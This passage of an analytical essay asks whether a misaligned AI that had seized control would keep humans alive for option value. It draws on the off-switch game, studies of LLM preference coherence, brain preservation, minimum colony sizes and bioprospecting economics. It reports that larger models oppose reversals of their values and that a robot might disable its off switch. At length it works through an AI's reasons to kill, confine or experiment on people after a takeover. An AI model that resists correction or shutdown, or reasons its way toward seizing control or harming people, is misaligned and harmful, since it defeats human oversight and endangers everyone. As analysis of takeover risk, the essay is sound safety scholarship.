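Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how much more likely the human is to allow the action as it gets better, and C is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done by itself. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the human's competence, and the second with the robot's confidence in its own guess. Uncertainty alone is therefore never enough, because a robot could be extremely unsure of its goal and still have no reason to consult someone whose answers are unrelated to that goal.

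Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) let the human send the robot messages about her preferences, and confirm that the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

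Two features of the game make it less reassuring about how people would fare after a takeover. First, the robot's only aim is to benefit the human, whereas most misaligned AIs would have some other aim. Second, the human is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if there were others, the robot might disable the off switch, consult those sources, and then decide. An AI that had taken over could read everything its makers ever wrote, so wanting to know what they intended might not lead it to keep them alive. Even if it did, the AI would need only the people who could tell it something, perhaps a few hundred engineers.

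### How settled are the preferences of current models?

Whether an AI would ever be unsure of its own goals is partly an empirical question, and researchers have begun to measure how consistent language models' preferences are. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then tested whether a single scale of value could predict each model's choices, and found that it predicted them better in more capable models. Circular preferences, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1% in the largest models.

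Mazeika and colleagues also measured how much models liked hypothetical futures in which their preference between two outcomes had flipped. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strong preferences. The researchers add that this doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values. If both trends continued, a much stronger AI would have settled goals and want to keep them. That would be the worst case for the option value argument, which relies on the AI being unsure of its future goals.

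Studies from 2026 make the first trend look less secure. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that it is easy to fit a scale of value to a fixed list of choices. They took 100 of the statements that Mazeika and colleagues had used and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. A model with coherent values should choose a statement at least as often when it becomes more attractive. They compared every version with 30 other statements and counted how often a model's choices followed this pattern, treating even one small dip as a failure. Without extra reasoning, the smallest GPT-5.4 model passed 25% of the time, the middle one 54% and the largest 41%. With reasoning, the rates rose to 58%, 74% and 59%. The test is strict, but the middle model's lead over the largest is hard to reconcile with coherence simply growing with scale.

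Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, suggest that a model may contain several consistent rankings, which they call a "parliament of thoughts", and draw on a different one each time. They gave seven open-weight models repeated choices about jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favored the old woman over the athlete. Chawla and colleagues show that random noise around one ranking can't explain such patterns, and that a mixture of rankings often predicts the choices better.

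A model whose choices take several rankings to fit isn't necessarily undecided about its values, because some models needed several rankings for the factual questions too. Fitting the choices of one small model, OLMo 3 7B, took nearly five rankings of American cities by population. City populations are a matter of fact, so part of what the method detects may be ignorance or confusion.

Stated preferences may also have little to do with what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found that a single scale predicted about 94% of seven models' choices. They then gave the models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. When the model had ranked that outcome highly, judges preferred its work 51% of the time, which is about chance. By contrast, urging the models to try hard improved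 the work in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) reports that the same model shows very different values when it answers multiple-choice questions and when it acts as an agent. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier findings that models' apparent consistency depends strongly on how researchers question them.

None of this is evidence that a model is uncertain about its goals in the way that creates option value. A person who orders a different ice cream every day may just be fickle. They are uncertain about their taste only if they think there is something to find out, and that uncertainty affects their choices only if they would give something up to find it out. None of these studies tested whether a model would accept a loss now to keep a choice open until it understood its own values better.

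The results are also weak evidence about a later, stronger system. All of these studies predate the strongest models available at the end of 2026, and an AI capable of seizing the world would presumably differ from those as well. The gains from reasoning in Ajayi and colleagues' results suggest that an AI with a lot of time to think might remove many of its inconsistencies. If it did so before a takeover, it would have little left to reflect on when it decided what to do with people. It might instead do so afterwards, as Turchin would advise, and no measurements so far indicate which order is more likely.

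### Why humans in particular?

If not knowing what it will need gives an AI a reason to keep humans, it also gives the AI a reason to keep everything else on Earth unchanged. The AI might one day need the Alps, or every species of beetle. But an AI that kept everything unchanged could never build anything. Turchin partly accepts this, since he counts the death of any individual person, and other losses of information, among the irreversible changes that an AI should avoid.

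The usual reply is that humans are hard to recreate. An AI that levels a mountain can record its shape and composition and pile up similar rock later if it wants the mountain back. Recreating humanity would mean recreating billions of people with their memories, languages and relationships, which came out of a long history that happened only once. In the earlier example, killing people and bringing them back if needed was the better plan unless bringing them back took more than 20 units, and humanity would come closer to meeting that condition than almost anything else on Earth.

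An AI that wants to keep its options open doesn't need a rule against all irreversible acts, which would paralyze it. It can weigh each thing separately, comparing the upkeep with the chance of needing it later and the difficulty of getting it back. By this test, most of the Alps would not be worth keeping, but humans might be.

But the reply also applies to rainforests and coral reefs, which would be very hard to rebuild and, unlike humans, couldn't plot against the AI. And being hard to replace is a reason to keep humanity only if the AI might want it back. Each snowflake is impossible to recreate, for example, but people have no reason to store them. To favour humans, the AI needs at least a vague idea of something it might want from them that it couldn't get from a reef.

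A small chance of regret could also be a reason for either choice, since an AI that might regret killing humans might equally regret sparing them. Turchin answers this Pascal-style objection by claiming that the choices are asymmetric, because an AI that spares people can still kill them later.

That answer deals with only some of the regrets. If the AI discovers in a century that humans are useless, or that it prefers a universe without them, it can kill them then and will have lost only the upkeep. But if humans have meanwhile helped to build a rival AI, or sabotaged something the AI can't replace, killing them won't undo the damage. If *r* is the chance of such a loss and *D* is its size, waiting in the earlier example is worth 2 − *rD*, so a one in fifty chance of losing 100 cancels the whole benefit. Guarding people more closely would lower the risk but raise their upkeep.

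The asymmetry also fails when the stakes are infinite, as in Pascal's original wager. Turchin suggests that the AI might discover that killing humans had infinite negative utility. It might equally discover that every day on which humans existed had infinite negative utility, after allowing a century of such days that it couldn't undo, since Turchin himself tells the AI that it can't act on the past. With infinite losses possible on both sides, the average that the AI is supposed to compare no longer has a definite value, and being able to kill people later doesn't restore one. The argument for waiting works better with modest numbers, where the AI has some grounds for thinking that it will need humans.

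## What could an AI still learn from living humans?

An AI would have good reason to keep humans alive if it expected to face questions that only they could help it answer. Nobody can list the questions it hasn't thought of yet, but the uses for humans that people have already proposed are the best guide to what those questions might be, and to whether living humans would be more useful than the alternatives.

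### Humans as a clue to aliens

In a 2012 online discussion, one participant argued that many kinds of superintelligence, though not necessarily all, would study their own origins intensely, even one that cared only about gold atoms. An AI that spreads through space may eventually meet a civilisation from another star, which could be the greatest threat it ever faces. To prepare, it has to guess what other civilisations are like and what sort of machines they build, and humans are its only example of an evolved species that builds thinking machines. The participant expected an AI to go on learning from this example for billions of years. Turchin similarly suggests that an AI might need people inside simulations of its own past to solve the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any aliens.

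Others in the discussion replied that one human generation would give the AI more than enough data. They also objected that, even if the AI could always learn more from humans, keeping them would be worthwhile only if studying them were a better use of additional resources than anything else the AI could think of.

A simple model supports them. Suppose the AI wants to know how aggressive civilisations are on average. Civilisations differ from one another with variance τ², and each study of humans measures human aggression with an error of variance σ². If the AI does *m* independent studies of humans and has no other evidence, the variance of its estimate is

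τ² + σ²/*m*.

If τ² and σ² are both 100, the variance is 200 after one study, 110 after ten, and 100.1 after a thousand. Studying humans more closely reduces only the part that comes from σ², and the AI would have to find a second civilisation to reduce the part that comes from τ².

The critics also listed other things the AI could study. It could examine AIs, which would exist anyway and might vary more than people do. It could design new life forms to test hypotheses, or watch other animals, which also evolved. It could raise some humans under controlled conditions and see many possible histories instead of one. And if civilisations usually give way to the machines they build, most of the aliens it meets will be machines, so AIs may be a better guide to them than humans are.

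I think the best reason for an AI to study living humans, rather than creatures it designs, is that anything it designs will share its mistakes. If it has misunderstood how evolution shapes minds, its artificial creatures will behave as the misunderstanding predicts. Humans came about without its help, so they can behave in ways it didn't predict.

But this is mainly a reason to preserve evidence of how humans lived before the takeover. People born a century later would have grown up under the AI's rule, so they would be poor evidence of how a civilisation behaves on its own. The people who remember building the AI are the most informative, and without life extension they would all die within about a century. The original participant was also content with experiments that create living humans, and an AI could create them without keeping the present ones alive.

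### Experiments on minds, societies and bodies

An AI with no interest in human health would learn little of use to it from human medicine. If it wanted to know how living cells make complicated chemicals, it could study yeast or mice. It could learn more from human minds, because only people can describe what a dream or a hallucination is like. Those descriptions would be useful to an AI that needed to understand consciousness, perhaps because it couldn't tell whether it was conscious itself. But this is a reason to keep humans alive only if consciousness matters to the AI's goals, and a goal like making paperclips doesn't obviously require a theory of consciousness.

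An AI might learn from human societies how large groups cooperate, split or adopt false beliefs. This could help if it had to manage billions of copies of itself or bargain with a rival. It could simulate societies instead, but errors in the theory behind a simulation would carry over into the results, so the AI would want to check those results against real people.

Real people might also use less energy than simulated ones. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, and an exact simulation of one might need far more. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expects the AI to avoid this problem by simulating people crudely. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), he compares these simulations to the citizens of the computer game SimCity, which models little about them beyond their opinions on traffic.

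Crude simulations are fine for an AI that knows what it wants to find out, but much less useful for questions it hasn't thought of, because it doesn't know which details it can safely leave out. A living person keeps all the details, including those nobody has yet thought to record. This seems to me the strongest link between research and option value, although an AI with good enough brain scans might not need the living person.

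Even then, few experiments would need billions of people. The typical error in an average falls with the square root of the number of subjects, so moving from 10,000 people to 8 billion makes the average about 900 times more precise. Hardly any question about individuals needs that much precision. Experiments on societies are different, because each society counts as a single subject. Eight billion people would make only 8,000 societies of a million each, and an AI comparing forms of government might want all of them. But it would then be dividing humanity into groups and deliberately giving some worse conditions than others.

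### Human-made data

AI companies trained today's language models largely on text that people wrote. In December 2026, Elon Musk said on *God Coded*, a podcast from the magazine Tablet, that superintelligence already converses better than most people. He found this unsurprising because its training data came from the conversations of all humanity. A Chinese translation appeared in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). An AI that still needed new human writing would have a reason to keep the writers alive.

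An AI that took over would still have everything people had already written, so its need for human data would be a reason to keep people alive only if it needed more. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that language models get worse when developers train each generation on the output of the last. In the same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that this doesn't happen if developers also keep the original human data in each generation's training set. An archive of human text can therefore replace much of the data that living people would provide.

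Two results from 2025 also show AI models depending less on fresh human data in mathematics and programming. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero to solve problems in both subjects by rewarding correct answers, without giving it worked solutions by humans. In a project called Absolute Zero, Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a model set its own programming problems and learn from solving them, while ordinary software checked the answers. Both models had first learned from a huge amount of human text, and both methods work best where a machine can check the answer. The results don't settle whether models still need fresh human data in subjects where only a person can judge the answer.

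Companies still pay people to write problems and grade answers, but much of this work teaches models what human users want. An AI that had taken over and had no users would not need to know that, unless its goal referred to human approval, like the AI in the earlier example that wanted its users to be satisfied. Such an AI might always need living people to tell it whether it had succeeded.

### Humans as a repair crew

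In the same December interview, Musk supported the idea, suggested by Vernor Vinge, that machines should keep people as a backup. He said that nobody can yet be sure how robust digital intelligence is, while humans have at least proved adaptable and resilient on Earth. He concluded that humans should remain as digital intelligence's last line of safety, even if technology greatly improves human brains.

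An essayist writing as A. Nobody gives the idea in more detail. Severe solar flares, electromagnetic pulses or a worldwide malfunction might disable an AI's computers and robots at the same time, despite shielding and spare parts. Humans would survive some of these events and are good at improvising repairs. The argument depends on humans and AIs failing independently. For example, a single bug may stop every copy of a program without affecting human brains.

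Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each century that a single failure stops every AI system, and that the surviving humans would restart them one time in five. Keeping humans for this purpose then makes sense only if the AI values its future at more than 50,000 times their upkeep for a century. An AI with galaxies to settle could easily value it that highly. But suppose it has also buried a spare machine, of a completely different design, that would restart everything nine times out of ten. Humans would then be useful only if that machine failed, and the AI would have to value its future at more than 500,000 times their upkeep for a century.

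A larger difficulty is that people who can rebuild an AI can also sabotage it or build a rival. In the example without the spare machine, humans improve the AI's chance of survival by 1 in 50,000 per century. If they also have a 1 in 50,000 chance per century of destroying it, the benefit disappears, however much the AI values its future. A. Nobody acknowledges that an AI might refuse to tolerate even a negligible threat.

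The essay also recommends that the AI make itself humanity's only source of comfort, security and essential resources, so that people will want to keep it running. This would make them a worse backup. If they could get food only from the AI's machines, whatever stopped the machines would soon starve the people meant to repair them. People who could feed themselves would be more likely to survive, but they would have less reason to turn the AI back on. The essay covers only part of this problem, where A. Nobody notes that a disaster that cut the caretakers off might lead them to question the AI's rule.

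Keeping humans as a backup to repair its machines differs from the other proposed uses because the AI can't wait to see whether it needs them and then decide. After a general failure, it couldn't decide anything. The backup is therefore closer to insurance than to postponing a choice. The AI can still learn whether it needs the insurance by finding out how reliable its machines are, but it would learn this slowly from experience. If the machines run for 1,000 years without a general failure, the AI can be 95% confident only that the yearly chance of one is below about 0.3%. If it couldn't establish their reliability by other means, this reason for keeping humans could outlast any research project.

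### Are humans ever the best tool?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject nearly all these proposals in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They recommend asking what the AI wants and how it could efficiently get more of it, then checking whether the answer involves people. They note that in chess, a human working with a program plays better than a human alone but worse than the program alone. Doctors who use AI to diagnose patients often do worse than the AI alone.

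They also consider the claim that an AI would value humans for their different point of view. They argue that even if varied advice helps a superintelligence, it could design minds that are far more diverse than humans and use much less energy.

This argument is persuasive about advice. It also weakens the case for keeping humans as a repair crew, because an AI that wanted a backup unlike itself could build one with no interest in overthrowing it. The argument is less persuasive about questions about humans themselves, but an AI would need some reason to ask those, and the main reason anyone has offered is that the answers could help it predict aliens.

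Their suspicion that people work backwards from a pleasant outcome seems fair to some of these proposals. For example, A. Nobody lists uses for humans and then admits that an AI could almost certainly design systems to do all of them. But an argument may be sound even if its inventor hoped it was.

### Would a curious AI find people too interesting to kill?

The uses so far all treat knowledge as a means to something else, such as surviving an encounter with aliens. The online essay *maximal curiousity is not useful* says this is the most common reason to care about truth but not the only one, and gives the example of a child who loves dinosaurs. An AI that studies humans as a means should stop when its resources would be more useful elsewhere, but one that valued knowledge for its own sake might continue even after the knowledge stopped being useful.

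Musk has based an approach to AI safety on this possibility. When he launched his company xAI in 2023, he said that a "maximally curious" AI would favour humanity because humanity is much more interesting than its absence, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He repeated the idea in July 2026 in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), saying that the most important thing for safety is for AI to be curious and as truth-seeking as possible, and that if it is, "I think it will foster humanity." He also said that the risk from AI isn't zero and that he has decided to look on the bright side.

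Musk gave his most detailed recent version of the argument in an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, broadcast in October 2026, which Huxiu also translated. He said that an AI with a desire to explore would naturally see human civilisation as a valuable sample of evolution, and that a human society spread over several planets would contain far more information, and be far more worth studying, than a dead universe. Another Chinese account of the interview, 新智元's *马斯克：人类在ASI面前是黑猩猩*, adds that such an AI would want to protect humans to see what they could become.

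Humans' future behavior is the most relevant thing to learn about for option value. An AI can learn from records what humans have done, but to see what they will do next, it has to let them continue living. This gives it a reason to keep them alive only while it can't predict their behavior well enough to lose interest.

In his 2023 reply, Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies rarely benefit. He argues that an AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or make half of humanity happy and the other half miserable as a control group. Even if it chose to study happy humans, it would eventually learn what there was to know. He notes that scientists have built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then gone back to measuring how long rats struggle before they drown.

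He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy their bodies because they were inconvenient, and run simulations until it understood intelligent life in general. Then it would lose interest and dismantle the Earth to build a particle accelerator.

An AI with the whole Earth at its disposal could replace humans with something more interesting, a choice Musk leaves out when he compares a universe containing humans with a dead one. Alexander asks whether it would prefer intelligent lizard-people, particularly after a thousand years of studying humans. Curiosity would protect humans only if the AI found them more interesting than anything else it could make from the same resources.

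Alexander's second objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI the right kind of curiosity. Developers reward behaviour that looks curious, but many goals could produce that behaviour. An AI that explored Guatemala and sent probes to Neptune might want to know where every atom in the solar system is, and the best way to achieve that would be to empty the solar system. An AI that was curious only about things that already exist might forbid people to have children, since children would complicate what it was studying.

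Another of his examples is an AI that measures how interesting something is by how much information it contains. One standard measure of information is the length of the shortest computer program that could reproduce the thing. A program can compress a million letters of Shakespeare, because English has patterns, but almost any string of a million random letters takes about as much space to describe as to write out. By this measure, noise contains more information than literature, and an AI maximising it would turn humans into random noise. Musk's 2026 remark about the information in human society is more vulnerable to this objection than his original claim that people are interesting, because it sounds closer to something an engineer could measure.

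Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* that a superintelligence that cared about truth above everything would be lethal, because happy, healthy, free humans are not an efficient way to produce truths. Musk and his critics seem to disagree mainly about whether curiosity would come with something like affection for its subject. A child who loves dinosaurs would be upset to see one die, but curiosity doesn't by definition require that reaction.

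### How the AI would treat people it kept for study

Musk told Isaacson that a superintelligence would probably treat humans as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, marking out a boundary and leaving them alone. But researchers also kept chimpanzees in laboratories for decades and infected them with hepatitis to test vaccines. Finding chimpanzees interesting is consistent with both treatments.

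An AI that wanted to know how civilisations develop might interfere very little, because interference would spoil the evidence. People in such a reserve could keep their families, governments and religions, but they would also still suffer famines and epidemics, because curing a plague would prevent the AI from seeing how a civilisation deals with one. In the 2012 discussion, a critic of the alien-prediction argument similarly said that people in accurate historical simulations would have the short lives and poor living conditions of the past.

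Answering other questions would require confining humans. Alexander mentions keeping humans in tanks and poking them to see what happens, and dissecting a few thousand to learn the basic principles. An AI with no concern for its subjects would avoid hurting them only if the harm interfered with the results.

A repair crew might have more comfortable lives. A. Nobody argues that the AI would want its caretakers to be happy, because contented people don't rebel and would work to protect their way of life. It would also be wary of altering their brains to make them obedient, since this might destroy the ingenuity that made them worth keeping. But A. Nobody expects the AI to keep very few of them, watch them constantly, control whether they had children, and raise them so that they never imagined another way of living. A. Nobody thinks they would feel they were living in a golden age, but doubts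 that the AI would bother to create one.

Option value would also give people a little protection from harmful experiments. An AI that might later need ordinary humans would be unwise to use up or alter all of them in its first round of research, for the same reason that it didn't kill everyone at the start. But it would be keeping the untouched group only as a reserve, and could experiment on its members whenever it thought of a question that needed them.

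## Would records, brain scans or a few survivors do as well?

An AI that wants humans available for some later need may not need eight billion living ones. A substitute such as records, brain scans or a small colony might meet the need. If the AI has a good substitute, it can kill everyone else and still have the option, so the option gives it a reason to look after the substitute. The living population is then worth to the AI only what it adds beyond the substitute that takes the fewest resources to keep.

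In the earlier example, the AI has a one in ten chance of needing humans for something worth 40, and sparing everyone until it finds out is worth 2. Suppose it can instead kill everyone now and keep records that take no upkeep and could provide a share *s* of that 40. If *s* is 0.3, the AI could get 12 from the records if the need arose. On average the records are worth 0.1 × 40*s*, or 4*s*, so they are worth more than sparing everyone when *s* exceeds one half.

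Keeping only records can therefore be the better plan even if records are much worse than people, because people need upkeep. Even records that fall below the threshold weaken the case for sparing anyone, since keeping people then adds only 2 − 4*s*. If *s* is 0.4, it adds 0.4, and the AI would do better to kill them if the first century's upkeep rose from 1 to more than 1.4.

The AI doesn't know *s*, however, and records have the same weakness as crude simulations, because their makers have to decide what to leave out before they know what will be needed. In 1967, the ecologist Derek Ratcliffe weighed eggshells from old collections and found that British peregrines' shells had become lighter in the late 1940s, which helped researchers discover what the pesticide DDT was doing to birds. The collectors had known nothing about DDT, but they had kept the shells, and drawings wouldn't have helped.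 An AI that is unsure of its needs has a similar reason to prefer stored brains to descriptions of people, and perhaps living people to stored brains.

### From text to the whole population

The main substitutes are listed here roughly from least to most continuing upkeep.

| Substitute | What the AI could still use | What it would lose for good |
|---|---|---|
| Text, images and genomes | Recorded history, science and human biology | Living memory and anything nobody wrote down |
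| Frozen embryos | New human bodies | Living memory, and any culture that children can't learn from records |
| Frozen brains | Possibly people's memories and personalities | Working societies, and whatever the freezing damages |
| Brain scans to run later | Possibly people who can answer new questions | Working societies, and whatever the scans omit |
| A small colony | Living people in one small society | Most people's memories, most languages, all large societies |
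| Everyone on Earth | All of these | The memories of people who die while the AI waits |

Text and genomes take up almost no space. At two bits per letter of DNA, the genomes of eight billion people would take up about 12 exabytes (12 billion gigabytes). Turchin's few milligrams of advanced computing material would hold roughly that much data. But text records a mind much less well than a genome records a body. Most people have written down very little of what they know, and many skills, such as calming a frightened child, are hard to learn from a description.

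Frozen embryos would let the AI produce living humans. In 2025, a woman in Ohio gave birth to a boy from an embryo frozen in 1994. An AI that had killed everyone would also need artificial wombs and some way to raise the children. They could learn languages from recordings, but only machines would raise them, and nobody knows how closely their society would resemble the one the AI had destroyed.

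### Frozen and scanned brains

Preserving brains could save much more, because memories seem to depend largely on how neurons connect. Nectome, a company that preserves brains, describes its method in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*. Technicians pump chemicals such as formaldehyde through the blood vessels to hold the tissue in place. They then add antifreeze slowly, so the brain doesn't shrink, and cool it for storage.

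According to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain*, an early version of the technology won a prize for preserving the connections throughout a pig's brain in a form that could last for centuries. The judges couldn't image the whole brain, so they examined randomly chosen samples at a resolution of 8 to 16 nanometres. A synapse, the junction between two neurons, is about 100 nanometres wide. The judges concluded that a researcher could trace each connection back to the neurons it came from.

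That version had to begin while the animal was still alive, which the law doesn't allow for humans. Nectome has since adapted it to begin after death, but found that it works only if started within about twelve minutes. The company's best-preserved human brain came from a man whose preservation began about 90 minutes after he died. The connections in that brain couldn't be traced, and some regions had received no preservative. Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026) reports the success with pigs but calls claims about reviving anyone highly speculative.

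Researchers have also examined brain tissue from a man who was short of oxygen for two days before he died and whose preservation began three hours after death. *Honey, I shrunk the brain* reports that after four years in liquid nitrogen, the samples were severely shrunken, but the researchers could still identify synapses. Identifying synapses is weaker evidence than tracing which neurons they connect.

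These limits matter less to an AI that has taken over, because it could ignore the law and begin while people were alive. It also wouldn't need to know how to read a brain when it killed the owner, because it could store the brain and develop the technology later, provided the necessary information survived.

Doctors are doubtful that preserving a brain would keep enough information to revive the person later. In McKenzie's *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026), 334 American physicians gave a median estimate of 25.5% for the chance that it would under ideal conditions. Few physicians work on brain preservation, and those who knew more about it gave somewhat higher estimates, although enthusiasts may also be more likely to read about it.

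Suppose the AI shares the doctors' estimate, and that stored brains would meet its need completely if preservation works and not at all if it doesn't. Killing everyone now and storing their brains is then worth 0.255 × 4, or 1.02, even if the storage takes no resources. Sparing everyone is worth 2. But the AI could do better by first testing preservation on a few people. It could then kill everyone and store their brains if the test succeeds, which is worth 4, or spare them if it fails, which is worth 2. If the test is quick and takes negligible resources, testing first is worth 0.255 × 4 + 0.745 × 2, or about 2.5.

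Uncertainty about whether the substitute would work is therefore a reason for the AI to delay killing people, but perhaps only until it has tested the substitute. In this example, most people survive only if preservation fails.

A scan that the AI could run as a working mind would be more useful than a stored brain, but it is further from what anyone can do in 2026. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes a simulated fruit fly that Eon Systems demonstrated in March. The simulation copies 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses from a real fly's brain and connects them to a virtual body, which walks, turns and grooms its antennae. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many.

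The simulated fly also can't form memories, because the model has no rules for how experience changes the connections. A human simulation with the same omission might answer a question but wouldn't remember hearing it. An AI might work out the missing rules by studying living brains, which is another reason not to kill everyone before it knows simulations made from its scans work properly.

### "Kill us in a reversible way"

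Turchin asks an AI that is going to kill people to freeze or scan their brains first, and to store the brains or the data almost forever, so that it can reconstruct the people if its situation changes. He also asks it to put off the killing for as long as possible. He expects the AI to be able to spare the resources for reconstruction because matter and computing power will probably be easier to obtain in the remote future. Turchin suggests elsewhere that an AI in a hurry to settle space could "borrow" humanity's atoms, uploading everyone first and recreating the Earth later.

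This advice fits the option value argument, because stored brains would make it easier to bring people back. But it is also dangerous for people who want to stay alive, because the more reversible killing them becomes, the weaker the AI's reason to delay it.

The AI might also never reverse the killing, even if it could. In the example, nine times out of ten it would leave the brains in storage or throw them away. If it did need them, it might reconstruct a few thousand people and run many copies of each, or extract the information it wanted without waking anyone. Turchin would like the AI to bring everyone back, but it would need a separate reason to do so, such as an agreement or concern for the people themselves.

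Preservation would also be slow. Nectome's procedure took about nine hours for a rat, not counting surgery. If it took as long for a human, preserving eight billion people within a year would require more than eight million machines running day and night. An AI that killed people quickly, for example with an engineered virus, would lose nearly all their brains, because few of the bodies would reach a machine within twelve minutes. So only an AI with plenty of time and firm control could follow Turchin's advice. Living people would also be less of a danger to such an AI, so it would be killing them mainly to save on their upkeep.

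Turchin also makes a stranger request, that the AI use a quantum random number generator to give humanity a very small chance of survival. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some world, so people would survive in a small share of worlds. This might comfort people who accept such an interpretation, but it preserves almost no option value for the AI, because in nearly every world it would have killed everyone and couldn't reach the survivors in other worlds.

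### How small could a colony be?

A colony of living people would avoid the uncertainty about preservation. Estimates of the smallest population that could last for many generations come mostly from studies of space travel, and they vary widely. In 2014, the anthropologist Cameron Smith estimated that a multigenerational voyage should begin with 14,000 to 44,000 people. In 2018, Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi simulated a voyage of more than 6,000 years and found that 98 people could be enough. Smith wanted a population that could withstand a disaster, while Marin and Beluffi assumed strict rules about who could have children with whom, which an AI could enforce more easily than a ship's captain could.

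Such a small colony would lose much of humanity's genetic variety. Ninety-eight people carry 196 copies of most genes, so the chance that at least one of them carries a given variant found in one copy in a thousand is 1 − 0.999¹⁹⁶, or about 18%. Frozen embryos and stored genomes could preserve the missing variants, so genetics alone gives an AI little reason to keep more than a few hundred people alive.

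Cultural losses would be harder to repair. People speak about 7,000 languages, so a colony of 14,000 could include two speakers of each, but they would soon need a few common languages. The colony couldn't show the AI how a country of a hundred million people governs itself. It would also have too few specialists to maintain the industries that make computer chips. After a general failure, it might be able to switch the AI's machines back on, but it probably couldn't build new ones.

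Even if the AI spared everyone, some of what people know now would be lost, since about 60 million people die each year. If brain preservation works, the AI could save their memories by preserving their brains when they die, without killing anyone. An AI that wanted as many options as possible would combine the substitutes in this way, and the option value of living people would then be only what they added to the rest of the collection.

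### How much does each extra person add?

A colony of 14,000 leaves out more than 99.999% of humanity. How much the AI would lose depends on how much each additional person adds, and economists have debated the same question about wild species. Drug companies search plants and animals for useful chemicals, which is called bioprospecting. Some conservationists hoped that companies would therefore pay to protect forests.

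Simpson, Sedjo and Reid (1996), in *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research*, found that one more species is worth little to drug research even under favourable assumptions. The reason appears in a formula from Simpson and Sedjo (1996), in *Investments in Biodiversity Prospecting and Incentives for Conservation*. Suppose each species has the same chance *p* of providing a drug worth *R*. If researchers already have *n* species to test, and delay and testing take nothing away, one more species adds

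*pR*(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The extra species helps only if it contains the drug, with probability *p*, and all *n* others don't, with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *n* is large, at least one of these probabilities is tiny. If a useful chemical is common, researchers will probably find it in another species. Resources for the Future's *Biodiversity Prospecting* gives the example of caffeine, which is in both tea and coffee. If the chemical is very rare, the extra species probably doesn't contain it.

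Simpson and colleagues assumed 250,000 plant species, a chance of 12 in a million that a species provides a given drug, a payoff of $450 million, and a testing cost of $3,600 per species. With about ten searches a year, an extra species is worth roughly $9,400 over all future years. But protecting one more hectare saves only about 0.002 of a species even in western Ecuador, the richest region they considered, so that hectare is worth about $21 to drug research.

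Rausser and Small (1999), in *Valuing Research Leads*, objected that researchers don't search at random. For example, frogs have no shell and defend themselves with poisons, so a company looking for a painkiller has a reason to start with them. A promising species is valuable because it spares the company many failed tests on other species. Using much of the same data, they estimated that the best land was worth about $9,000 a hectare. They agreed that species with no special promise were worth almost nothing.

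Costello and Ward (2007), in *Search, bioprospecting, and biodiversity conservation*, showed that the order of searching explained very little of the difference. When they kept Rausser and Small's figures but made companies search in random order, the value of the best land fell only from $9,177 to $8,836 a hectare. Most of the gap came from other assumptions, such as Rausser and Small's omission of species outside the eighteen richest regions, which alone raised the value of land 12.5 times. Using figures supported by published research, Costello and Ward estimated an average of $1.23 a hectare for the richest region, or $14 if some species were known to be more promising than others.

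The formula gives an equally discouraging result for people. Suppose the AI turns out to need someone with a particular trait, such as an unusual immune system or way of thinking, and each person has it with probability *p*. Whatever *p* is, keeping the last of eight billion people adds at most about one 22-billionth of what the trait is worth. In the earlier example, the need has a one-in-ten chance of arising and meeting it is worth 40, so this person adds at most 1.8 ten-billionths, which is less than an equal share of the expected upkeep, 2.5 ten-billionths. The AI would therefore do better to spare fewer than eight billion people, however rare the trait.

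How many fewer people the AI should keep depends on how rare the trait is. If upkeep is proportional to numbers, the AI should keep adding people until the next one adds less value than their upkeep. It should keep about 17,000 people if one in a thousand has the trait, about 10 million if one in a million has it, and about 500 million if one in 100 million has it.

Rausser and Small's objection makes this worse for most people. They prove that when one source becomes more promising, every other source loses value. If an AI had reason to think that engineers or speakers of rare languages were the most likely to be useful, it would have more reason to keep them alive and less reason to keep everyone else alive.

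But each survivor becomes more valuable as fewer remain. Costello and Ward calculated that if Earth had only 62,500 plant species left, a hectare of the richest land would be worth $700 to drug research instead of $1.23. Likewise, an AI that had killed most of humanity would have much more reason to spare the next person than it had at the start. So option value protects better against extinction than against mass killing.

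The comparison with plants fails where the AI needs groups of people rather than individuals. A researcher can test one plant without the others, but an economy or a democracy consists of many people interacting. Killing nine people in ten would destroy most large institutions, including any the AI might later want to study, and the survivors couldn't show it what those institutions had been like.

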